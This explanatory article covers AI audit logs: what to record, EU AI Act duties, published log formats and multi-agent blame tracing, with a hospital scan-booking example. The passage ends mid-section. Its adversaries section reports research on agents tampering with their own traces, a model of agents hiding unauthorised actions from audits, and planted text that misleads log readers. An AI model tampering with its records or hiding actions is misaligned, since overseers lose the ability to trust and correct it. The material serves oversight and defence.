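# AI audit logs: making them useful to overseers and safe from attackers

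## What an AI audit log contains, who reads it and who attacks it

An AI audit log is a time-ordered record of the requests an AI system received, the steps it took, and the approvals that people gave or withheld. The organisation that runs the system, called the operator, usually keeps the log so that an overseer can later check what happened. The overseer may be a regulator, an auditor, an outside evaluator, a court or the operator's own safety team.

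Computer systems had audit logs long before AI, but the logs matter more now because AI systems act as agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these agents delete files, send messages and issue payments. When such an action does harm, someone has to establish what happened and who was responsible, which is partly why the EU's AI Act will require automatic logging in high-risk systems. These logs are also worth stealing because they may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning, personal data and details of access credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a complete log as "a high-value target" for this reason.

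### Audit log, debugging output and training record

Definitions of *audit log* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include "a chronological record of system activities" and "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". The second is closer to what an overseer cares about. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a NIST draft, ties each log entry to one event, meaning something observable that happened in a computer system. In a draft international standard for AI systems from ISO/IEC (2025), two standards bodies that work jointly, an entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for whoever or whatever produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026 but was not yet final, according to *Two standards, one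 architecture* (Smith, 2026).

Debugging output can look much like an audit log, but engineers write it for themselves, to find faults. They may switch it off, drop fields to save space, or delete it once the fault is gone. An audit log is for readers who were not present for the events it records and may not trust the people who were. ISO/IEC list debugging and auditing as separate purposes of logging, and their draft requires organisations to protect logged information with those purposes in mind.

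Debugging output makes poor evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a log which shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the event. In another of their scenarios, the log shows that an agent looked up customer records and sent an email. It omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent had changed the content and tried again, and that a person had approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the two recorded steps cannot tell whether the agent sent the email without incident or kept trying until it got round a rule.

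A training record describes how a model was made. Experiment-tracking tools save the settings, datasets, code versions and test scores of each training run, mainly for developers, as Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) explain in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. The record does not show what the model later did for a particular patient, and it often does not show who approved the model's release.

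Overseers need to link records of an AI system's use to records of its training. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system whose AI assistant drafts visit notes, and whose safety office notices many late follow-ups of abnormal test results in cases where clinicians used the assistant. The reviewers need to know which version of the assistant was active at each visit, which prompt templates it used, and how often clinicians accepted its drafts almost unchanged. If the audit log records the model version at the start of every session, reviewers can find the training record for the version used at each visit.

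A transcript is the full text of one AI run: the prompts, the model's reasoning, its outputs, and its tool calls (requests to other software) with their results. An audit log may contain whole transcripts, parts of them, or only references to transcript files stored elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers of agents to capture most of this material, including plans that the agent rejected.

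### An example: a hospital books a scan

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule appointments. A clerk asks it to book an MRI scan for a patient, and the session leaves eight entries in the log.

| Entry | Event | Use to an investigator | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session start and model version | Identifies the model that ran | Very little |
| 2 | Staff prompt | Shows what the clerk asked for | The patient's name and complaint |
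| 3 | Request for the patient record | Shows whose record the agent requested, and how much of it | Patient number, perhaps an access credential |
| 4 | Record returned | Shows what information the model had | The medical record itself |
| 5 | Model proposes the scan | Shows the choice and any stated reasons | Medical details repeated in the reasons |
| 6 | Human approval | Shows who approved what, and when | The name of someone worth impersonating |
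| 7 | Booking call | Shows what the agent actually ordered | Perhaps a credential for the booking system |
| 8 | Confirmation | Shows whether the booking went through | Where the patient will be, and when |

Suppose the patient has a pacemaker, which can make an MRI scan dangerous, and a radiographer notices this only when the patient arrives. The hospital's safety team opens the log. If the record in entry 4 includes the pacemaker but the proposal in entry 5 doesn't account for it, the model made a mistake. If entry 4 doesn't include it, the fault may lie in the records system, or in entry 3, where the agent may have asked for only part of the file. If the scan in entry 7 is a different kind from the one the clinician approved in entry 6, the agent went beyond its approval.

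Entry 6 is especially important. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check against a log, such as "this tool requires prior approval", and allow three results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to decide, which they write as ⊥. They prove that the result is ⊥ whenever a rule needs a field that is missing from every step that could have supplied it. So if the hospital's software never records who approved a booking, nobody can check from the log whether an authorised person did, for this scan or any other, no matter how many other events the software logs.

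A thief would rank the entries differently. Entry 4 is valuable because it is a copy of a medical record outside the system the hospital built to protect such records. Any credentials in entries 3 and 7 could be even more valuable, because they might give access to every other patient's records. The investigator can do without most of the credentials, but entry 4 is harder to leave out because the safety team needs it to settle the pacemaker question.

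### Four properties, and how they conflict

A good audit log is complete (every event that matters has an entry), unaltered (nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it), confidential (only people with a right to an entry can read it) and readable (an overseer can find and understand what is relevant in the time available). An unaltered log is easily mistaken for a complete one, because if someone removes entry 6, the other seven may still be exactly as the software wrote them.

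A more complete log exposes more confidential information. Instead of copying the patient's record into entry 4, the hospital could keep only a fingerprint of it and a summary without the personal details. Halo-record, an open-source logging tool, works roughly like this, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. The safety team could use the fingerprint to confirm that a record produced later is the one the agent received. But if a nurse has since added the pacemaker to the file, and the hospital kept no earlier version, the team can no longer find out whether the agent had that information.

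Protecting a log against alteration can also harm confidentiality. Append-only storage allows new entries but not edits or deletions, so if the clerk accidentally pastes a password into the prompt in entry 2, it stays there for every later reader to see.

The length of audit logs also makes them hard to read. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Help Net Security calculated that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without sleep to read them all. The investigators could also retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Encryption makes logs even harder to read, because a reader can't simply search an encrypted entry 4 for the word "pacemaker".

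Nian and colleagues would leave confidentiality off the list, since they class privacy as a constraint on how operators collect and keep evidence and not as part of the definition of an auditable system. That makes more sense for an auditor with a case to decide than for the hospital, which has to decide beforehand whether to log entry 4 at all and may well decide against it if it expects the log to leak.

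### Five adversaries

An outside thief mainly wants to read the log, because any medical records and credentials in it can be sold. Thieves have already targeted stored prompts. A thief who got in by taking over the agent also has a reason to erase the entries that show the break-in.

An employee whose job includes reading the log can misuse that access out of curiosity or for a bribe, for example to look up a neighbour or to sell what the log contains about a well-known patient. Each look resembles ordinary work, and because the employee may want only one entry, an alarm for bulk copying won't detect the theft.

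The operator is a harder case, because it controls the software, the storage and often the keys. After the pacemaker incident, the hospital might want entry 6 to show an approval that nobody gave, or want the whole session to disappear. An operator that holds the only copy of a log can delete an embarrassing day, recompute the fingerprints that protect the rest, and hand over a file with no visible inconsistency, according to Help Net Security. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told the site that a vendor who offers its own logs and asks for trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". Kuan plans to fund the project with a paid service that addresses this problem, so the remark is partly a sales pitch, but it is hard to disagree with. Controls that the hospital runs itself will do little to reassure a regulator who suspects the hospital.

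An AI agent is also an adversary when it can access the log of its own actions. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the agents tested could alter their own records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logging that resists tampering by the agents themselves.

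More frequent audits are a poor substitute for keeping the log out of the agent's reach. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, reports on a working paper by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, who modelled an agent that can take an unauthorised action and then try to conceal it. In the model, a higher chance of an audit deters some violations but leads the agent to hide the rest more thoroughly. This result is theoretical, not based on measurements of real agents, and it holds only as far as agents respond to incentives as the model assumes. It is still a reason to protect the log in this way before spending more on audits.

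The remaining adversary plants text and may never touch the log's storage. Agents copy a lot of text that outsiders wrote into their logs, such as emails, web pages and referral letters. Someone who gets a sentence into the patient's file therefore gets it into entry 4, and can word it to mislead whoever reads the log later. For example, an attacker could write in a referral letter that a consultant had approved the scan, which might satisfy a hurried reviewer who searches for "approved". An AI program that reads logs for the overseer might even treat planted text as an instruction. Tools that detect tampering do not help against this adversary, because the log can still be a complete and unaltered record of what the agent received.

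### The cryptographic tools

NIST's *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government* (2020) explains that cryptography can keep data confidential, reveal changes to it and establish where it came from. But cryptography cannot make software write a log entry. Most cryptographic methods depend on a key, a string of bits that controls the operation and that someone usually has to keep secret.

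A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. SHA-256 turns an input of practically any length into a 256-bit hash. Route Fifty's *Guidelines released for secure use of digital signatures, hashing* (2009) lists it among the five methods then approved for US government use. Changing one digit of the time in entry 6 produces a completely different hash. However, computing a hash takes no key, so whoever edits the entry can also compute a new hash to match. Comparing hashes reveals the edit only if a copy of the old hash is stored somewhere the editor cannot reach. A hash also doesn't hide data that people can guess. A thief can find the patient number behind a hash by hashing every possible number and looking for the match.

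A secret-key authentication code is a fingerprint of a message that only a keyholder can compute. The sender computes the code, and the recipient recomputes it with the same key and compares the two (Route Fifty, *New version of FIPS hashing standard approved*, 2008). A match shows that nobody without the key changed the message, but it cannot settle a dispute between keyholders. If the hospital and its regulator share a key, either could have written entry 6, and a court could not tell which one did.

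Digital signatures solve that problem with a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. Only the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it, so the regulator can verify the hospital's signature without being able to forge it. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of their four-level scale of log integrity because outsiders can check them without relying on the original system. But a signature is no evidence that the text is true, because a hospital can also sign a false approval.

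Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble the data. Public-key encryption uses one key to scramble and another to unscramble, so the hospital's logging software could hold only the scrambling key, and a thief who took over that software could not use it to read older entries. Encryption does not stop anyone from deleting entries they cannot read, and if the hospital loses the unscrambling key, the safety team can no longer read the log.

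AI has recently cast doubt on some of these methods. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods chosen to withstand quantum computers. The statement does not name the weak methods, but *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) says they are probably the older ones that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace. It quotes the head of the network company Cloudflare, who advises organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Many digital signatures use one or the other. US government guidance is more reserved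 and does not describe any of these methods as broken (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A presidential order gives the most important systems until 2031 to change their signatures.

Symmetric encryption looks safer. In July an Anthropic model found a better attack on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric method, cut down from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, saw no threat to the full version and thought it more significant that the model had found nothing stronger.

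Weak signatures are a worse problem for an audit log than for a website. A browser needs a signature to be secure only for the length of a connection, but entry 6 may be needed as evidence in court years after the hospital signed it. By then, anyone who has learned to forge the old signatures could produce a backdated approval. That is a good reason to sign new logs with post-quantum methods. It would also be wise to keep the software able to switch methods again, because some of the new standards rest on mathematical structures called lattices, and Matishak and Martin report that separate results published by Anthropic lowered the company's own long-term confidence in one class of them.

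## What the law requires AI operators to record

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logging only in high-risk AI systems, and this duty does not apply yet. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, which usually means recognising people at a distance by their faces. The second covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where the laws listed in Annex I already require an outside assessment before sale. This group includes some medical devices.

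The Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. In the MRI example, the hospital is the deployer and the company that sold it the scheduling agent is the provider. If the hospital had built its own agent, it would be both.

### What Article 12 requires

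According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. This is a design requirement, so it falls on the provider.

Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes, but for most systems it doesn't list what to log. The first purpose is to identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The second purpose is to help the provider monitor the system after sale, and the third is to help the deployer monitor it in use. The third purpose matters to the hospital because a deployer with reason to think that a system endangers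 health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

How much to log depends on what is "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. That leaves a lot to the provider's judgement, so two companies selling similar agents could reasonably log different things.

The exception is remote biometric identification systems, which must record at least when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. Normally two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. After a wrongful arrest, an investigator could use such a log to find the image, the database and the people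 who confirmed the match. The log would be less useful for studying people the system failed to recognise, because the minimum requirements don't cover input that produced no match. This omission is easy to defend, since recording that input would mean keeping the face of everyone who walked past the camera.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. These duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so the vendor probably has to keep the scheduling agent's log if it runs the agent on its own servers, and the hospital has to if it runs the agent itself.

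Other EU or national laws can override the six-month period. The Act specifically mentions data-protection law, which may require earlier deletion. Financial institutions subject to EU internal-governance rules keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Article 18 of the amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years, much longer than the six months for logs. A regulator investigating a two-year-old scan might therefore find a full description of how the agent was supposed to work but no log of what it did.

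The phrase about control leaves another gap when the vendor built the agent on another company's model. That company may hold parts of the record, such as the model's reasoning, that neither the vendor nor the hospital controls. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The article does not mention logs, but that agreement is the obvious place to settle who keeps them.

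### Who can demand to see them

An authority can access the logs under a provider's control by making a reasoned request, and must keep them confidential (Article 21). The Act has no equivalent provision for deployers, who are only required to "cooperate" with the authorities.

According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, get full access to a provider's documentation and the data it used to develop the system. They can also get the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed. Logs are not listed, but Article 74 also extends the authorities' general product-safety powers to everyone the Act regulates, including powers to request information and inspect premises. A hospital using an AI system would probably have to hand over its log if asked, but the Act could have made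 this plainer, since the deployer may hold the only copy.

Police forces that use a high-risk system to identify people after the event, for example from recorded footage, must also document each use in the police file. They must show this record to the authorities on request, except for sensitive operational data.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not change Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26, and affects logging mainly by delaying the duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for systems linked to Annex I products. The EU's reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

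Many high-risk systems will be exempt even after those dates. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, and the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. A vendor that sells its first copy of an Annex III system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without the logging that Article 12 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter for a public hospital.

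The Omnibus could also narrow the logging duties for some products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit the provider's duties, including those in Articles 12, 19 and 21. This could affect medical devices, among other products. The Commission could not limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would still have to keep whatever log its device produced. For machinery, the EU is moving the requirements into machinery law, and equivalent requirements are due by August 2028.

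The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, can now order a company to retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, and can fine a company that disobeys. Without such an order, the six-month minimum would let a company delete logs during a longer investigation. The power covers AI in the largest online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It would not normally apply to a hospital that bought its agent from someone else.

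National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also obtain information that the Act requires companies to keep. They have to go through the market surveillance authority, which can request the information from the provider or the deployer.

### Two technical standards

Article 12 is general, so most of the practical detail will come from two technical standards. These are voluntary, but companies have a strong incentive to follow them because once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

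ISO/IEC 24970 is the draft international logging standard from the previous section. The draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups:

- events in normal operation, such as a user's request, a software error or a possible attack
- findings from automated monitoring, such as signs of bias or inputs of a kind the system was not built for
- actions by the people overseeing the system.

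It also separates required from recommended information and covers third-party access to logs. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is a reason to doubt that any fixed list of fields would have worked in Article 12.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is about complying with the Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing it at the Commission's request, and it builds on ISO/IEC 24970. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires the provider to decide how much traceability its system needs by looking at the hazards, including whether any of the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must arrange for logs to last until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. If an injury came to light a year after a scan, for example, the logs would need to last well beyond six months.

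The draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not happen. Under that definition, a system could log that a booking went ahead without the usual approval, even though nobody did anything at the approval step.

Smith describes the two standards as layers. ISO leads on the technical specification, and the European bodies then fit it into EU law, with an annex that maps each part of the standard to the Act. A 1991 cooperation agreement between ISO and CEN is meant to keep them from duplicating work.

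In June 2026 the European standard was further from completion than ISO/IEC 24970, which was already a final draft. The European standard had gone out for public enquiry on 28 May, more than fifteen months after the due date in the standards catalogue. The catalogue gives its publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties start. Another long delay would leave providers building their logs before they knew what the standard required.

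### Whether Article 12 requires tamper-evident logs

The text of Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs, meaning logs built so that anyone checking them can detect a later change. It does not mention hashes, signatures, append-only storage or any other protection against editing. A system that automatically wrote its entries to an ordinary file, which any administrator could change, might well satisfy the wording.

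The argument that Article 12 implicitly requires protecting logs from tampering rests on the word *traceability*. The article requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. The draft European standard explains this as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or provider to verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market, and within its intended purpose. On this view, traceability requires integrity, because an authority can't verify much from a log that a hospital might have rewritten.

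That is a good argument about what a log needs, but it is weaker as a reading of the law. Calling an editable log "worthless" is an overstatement, because such a log can still help a provider find faults in its own product, which is one of the three purposes. For a low-stakes system, ordinary access controls and a backup could be "appropriate".

The Act covers security separately in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This helps somewhat against an outside thief, although a thief who only erases log entries has not obviously altered any of those things. The duty is weakest against the adversaries an overseer has most reason to worry about. It helps very little against the operator, because a hospital administrator who rewrites entry 6 is not a third party and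 may be fully authorised to use the storage system. An AI agent that edits the record of its own actions is not obviously a third party either.

A company can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This makes falsifying a log riskier, but the AI Office has to discover the falsification first, which is difficult if the log isn't protected against editing.

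The European standard may fill part of the gap, since the draft has a clause on log protection and defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". But following the standard would be only one way to comply with the Act. A vendor who tells the hospital that Article 12 obliges it to buy a tamper-evident log is overstating the law, even if the hospital would be wise to have one.

### The hospital's eight entries

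The scheduling agent may not be high-risk. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like service efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component, and a booking assistant seems to fit that description. But the definition does include systems whose failure would endanger health, and an agent that can book an MRI for a patient with a pacemaker might qualify. The Commission consulted until 23 June 2026 on draft classification guidelines that cover AI agents, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

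If the agent counts as high-risk, the three purposes in Article 12 determine what its software must be able to log. The answers below are one interpretation of those purposes, and an authority could disagree with some of them.

| Entry | Event | Does Article 12 require it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session start and model version | Almost certainly | Shows whether the hospital was running the version that the provider had assessed |
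| 2 | Staff prompt | Probably, though perhaps not word for word | Shows whether staff used the agent for its intended purpose |
| 3 | Request for the patient record | Probably | Asking for only part of the file could lead to a dangerous booking |
| 4 | Record returned | The event, probably; a full copy, probably not | A reference is enough if the hospital can retrieve the same version later |
| 5 | Model proposes the scan | Almost certainly, but not necessarily its reasons | This is the output that creates the risk |
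| 6 | Human approval | Probably, but not necessarily the approver's name | Shows whether human oversight took place |
| 7 | Booking call | Almost certainly, but not the credential | Shows what the agent did |
| 8 | Confirmation | Probably | Shows whether the mistake could reach the patient |

aai-institute's engineering guide *Record keeping* supports the general approach. It recommends logging every time a model produces an output, with details of the circumstances, and links such a log to all three purposes. For example, engineers could use the log to find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour. The guide also links records of training data to the first purpose, so a provider that follows it would keep more than the eight entries.

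For entry 4, the Act requires less than an investigator might expect. It expressly requires a biometric system to log the input that led to a match, but has no equivalent rule for the medical record used to propose a scan. The hospital could therefore log a reference to the record and leave out the sensitive text.

The treatment of entry 6 is harder to justify. The Act requires a biometric system's log to identify the people who verified a match, but it has no such rule for the clinician who approves a scan. A log that records only "approved" and a time might therefore comply with Article 12, even though it omits the name the safety team needs. If the clinician gave the approval in separate hospital software, entry 6 might fall outside the AI system's automatic log, and so outside Article 12.

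## What to capture, and how to notice when entries are missing

To reconstruct a decision, an overseer needs more information than Article 12 requires, and the software can record most of it only when the decision is made.

### One entry in full

Entry 7 of the hospital example, the booking call, could look like this:

| Field | Question it answers | Value in entry 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Session and number | Where does this entry belong, and is one missing before it? | Session 2291, entry 7 |
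| Time | When did it happen? | 14 January, 10:42:07.318 UTC |
| Acting agent | Who acted? | Scheduling agent, version 2.1.0 |
| On behalf of | For whom? | Clerk C-118, radiology desk |
| Model | Which model made the choice? | The model requested, and the exact version that answered |
| Configuration | What instructions, tools and settings did it have? | Configuration 41 |
| Prompt | What did the clerk ask for? | Reference to entry 2 |
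| Retrieved data | What did the model know? | Reference to entry 4: patient record, version 17, with its hash |
| Tool call | What did the agent do? | Book MRI, lower back, 21 January, 09:30, patient P-3071 |
| Result | Did it work? | Not known yet; entry 8 will record it |
| Human approval | Who allowed it, and what exactly did they allow? | Entry 6: clinician D-052, with a hash of the request they saw |
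| Parent event | What led to this? | Entry 5, the model's proposal |
| Recorder | Which software wrote this entry? | The hospital's gateway |

The model field holds two values because a request for a model by its general name may go to whichever version the provider is running that day. The configuration number identifies the agent's standing instructions, its list of tools, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. A vendor can change any of these without changing the model, and one careless edit to the instructions could stop the agent from checking for implants.

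The hash in the approval field ties the approval to one request. If the agent changes the scan after the clinician has approved it, the hash of what it booked won't match. The parent is entry 5, the proposal, because it led to the booking. Entry 6, the approval, came immediately before the booking but only permitted it.

### Two published formats

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for AI agents. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF listed the first version, posted in March 2026, as an individual's document, so it carries no endorsement. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them.

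Version 01, dated 19 August 2026, requires twelve fields in every entry: an ID, the time, the agent, the agent's version, the session, the type of action, its details, its outcome, how strongly the agent's identity was verified, the previous entry's ID, the previous entry's hash, and whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The last field is new. Operators could comply with the previous version by writing every entry after the action, but a denial logged afterwards is no evidence that a check stopped anything.

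The draft makes the model's name optional, so a hospital could comply with it and still be unable to tell which model proposed the scan. The draft also forbids raw prompts and outputs in the log and replaces them with hashes. An operator that doesn't store the text separately will have only the hashes and be unable to read the originals.

The draft has no obvious place to record that a clinician simply agreed with the agent. It has an entry type for an agent that refers a decision to a person, and an optional field for a person who intervenes or overrules the agent. It also recommends identifying the person who intervenes by a pseudonym or a role. The safety team could not tell from a role such as "clinician" which person was involved, which is the same gap that Article 12 leaves.

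Operators should check the draft's account of the law before relying on it. It still gives August 2026 as the date for the EU's logging duties, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, as a standard on the AI system life cycle.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for software monitoring data. Its basic unit is a span, which records one operation, such as a call to a model, and links it to the larger operation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's attribute list, *Gen AI*, has fields for most of what the hospital needs, including the documents an agent retrieved and the arguments and result of each tool call. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August.

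Most of the useful content is not captured by default. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specified that software should not capture instructions, prompts or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are sensitive and often large. For live systems with sensitive data, the conventions recommended storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference in the span, but a common format for that reference was still to be defined. They also allowed sampling, which means keeping only some of the spans. Sampling suits an engineer watching average response times, but it leaves an overseer unable to tell whether a missing span was dropped deliberately or lost.

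| Field | Sharif's draft | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Agent and version required | Agent name, ID and version available |
| For whom | No field | No field in the generative-AI list |
| Model | Optional | Model requested, when available; exact version that answered recommended |
| Configuration | Hash recommended at the start of a session | Settings recommended; instructions off by default |
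| Prompt | Optional, hash only | Full text, off by default |
| Retrieved data | Hash only | Full text, off by default |
| Tool call and result | Tool name and hashes required | Tool name recommended; contents off by default |
| Human approval | Referrals and overrides only | No field |
| Time | Required | Start and end of each span |
| Parent | Previous entry | Larger operation |
| Protection against changes | Hash chain required, signature optional | None in the attribute list |

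TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* makes the same complaint about approvals, and adds that nothing in OpenTelemetry's conventions ties an approval to the action it authorised. The conventions suit developers, who rarely need to prove that somebody approved an action. A hospital could reasonably take its content fields from OpenTelemetry and its rules on order and timing from Sharif, but it would have to add its own fields for the approval and the person on whose behalf the agent acted.

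### Links between several agents

Suppose the hospital has one agent summarise the patient's record, a second choose the scan and a third book it. If the first leaves out the pacemaker, the third agent's log will still look faultless. An investigator has to trace the mistake back through the messages between agents, which is hard to do from the order of entries alone. In Sharif's draft, an entry's "parent" is only the entry before it. The draft does link a tool's result to the call that produced it, and an action to its authorisation, but it doesn't link a proposal to the data behind it.

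Du and Chen (2026) designed *Audita* to record what led to each command in factories and warehouses where language models control robots. Every message contains its author, its content, citations of the earlier messages it acts on, the change its author intends to make in the world, and a signature. The system rejects a command with no citations, and the recipient of each message signs a receipt. Citations and receipts also help to detect gaps, because they show that a message existed even if it is missing from the record.

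After an accident, Audita works backwards from the harm:

1. It follows the citations to collect every message that could have contributed.
2. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as an order to a robot that someone had already stopped.
3. It looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and grades each message in the set.
4. It reruns the episode without those messages to confirm the result.
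5. It checks whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance.

The grade is ρ = 1/(|X| + |W|). X is the set of messages to remove, and W is the set of other messages, if any, that the test has to hold fixed at what actually happened. A command that caused the harm by itself scores 1. If two agents each gave an order that was enough to cause a collision, removing one order doesn't prevent the collision, so X contains both and each scores ½. A warning that an agent should have sent but didn't also counts as a possible cause.

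Du and Chen tested this by injecting faults into teams of language models solving school maths problems. They measured error as the total distance between the reported and true responsibility of each agent. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.159, without access to the correct answers. Some of that difference comes from the scoring. The true values are based on the same theory of responsibility and the same duties that Audita uses. The language model could also name only one culprit, and 138 of the 145 failures had more than one. Without its duty check, Audita's error was 0.408.

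They also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents whose structures come from 42 public accident records. Audita's error was zero on every type, but this result is less impressive because the same team designed the simulator and the method, although separate code computed the answers. The results on 300 blameless accidents are more persuasive. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, whereas the language-model judges assigned blame every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. This is a reason for caution about having a model read logs and assign fault.

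The signatures also mattered. When Du and Chen forged messages in an unsigned copy of the record, they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed record.

An agent can still cite a message dishonestly. In 600 further incidents, attackers with valid keys arranged their own behaviour so that an innocent agent actually became a cause of the harm. Audita reported the innocent agent as a cause every time but never as culpable, because it had broken no duty. Audita also can't trace influence outside the record. When the team moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, 15.7% of the responsibility became invisible, though Audita blamed nobody wrongly.

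Recording all this takes little storage, at 393 bytes a message and 118 kilobytes an incident. The causal analysis takes much more computing, and its running time roughly doubles with each additional message that might be a cause, from just under a second for eight to about a minute for fourteen. It also depends on rerunning events. On 184 ordinary logs from another benchmark, where neither reruns nor signatures were available, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges. So the hospital would gain most from the citations and signatures, which it could start recording now, and perhaps little from the causal analysis if it rents its model.

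### Why a rerun can't check an entry

Giving the model the same prompt and record again to see whether it proposes the same scan is not a reliable way to check entry 5. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it might propose something different even if the entry is accurate.

Recording the seed, the number that starts the random process, only partly solves the problem. According to OpenTelemetry's description of the field, requests with the same seed are only "more likely" to return the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total. A busy server processes many requests together, which changes the order. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

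Du and Chen got exact reruns only with fixed model weights, recorded seeds and tool versions, and one rerun at a time on an otherwise idle server. A hospital that runs an open-weight model could meet these conditions, but one that uses a provider's hosted model can't. If the provider retires the version named in the log, the hospital can no longer run it at all. A rerun also needs the patient's file as it stood on the day of the original run, and a copy of the booking system so that it doesn't make a second real booking.

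With a hosted model, investigators can still estimate how often something happens. To test whether a missing pacemaker note caused bad bookings, they could run the case n times as it was and n times with the note added. Under Du and Chen's rule, they would accept the missing note as a cause only if the observed fall in harm exceeded a chosen margin by 2√(ln(4/α)/(2n)), where α is the accepted chance of a false finding. With α at 5% and 100 runs of each kind, the fall must exceed the margin by about 30 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 points takes nearly 900 runs of each kind.

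Seeds and versions are worth recording because they let investigators test the right model under the right settings and learn what it tends to do. But a rerun can't establish what the model did on 14 January, and a result that differs from entry 5 isn't evidence of tampering. The software therefore has to save the output when the model produces it.

### Where to record

The software could record events inside the agent, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the tool that receives the call.

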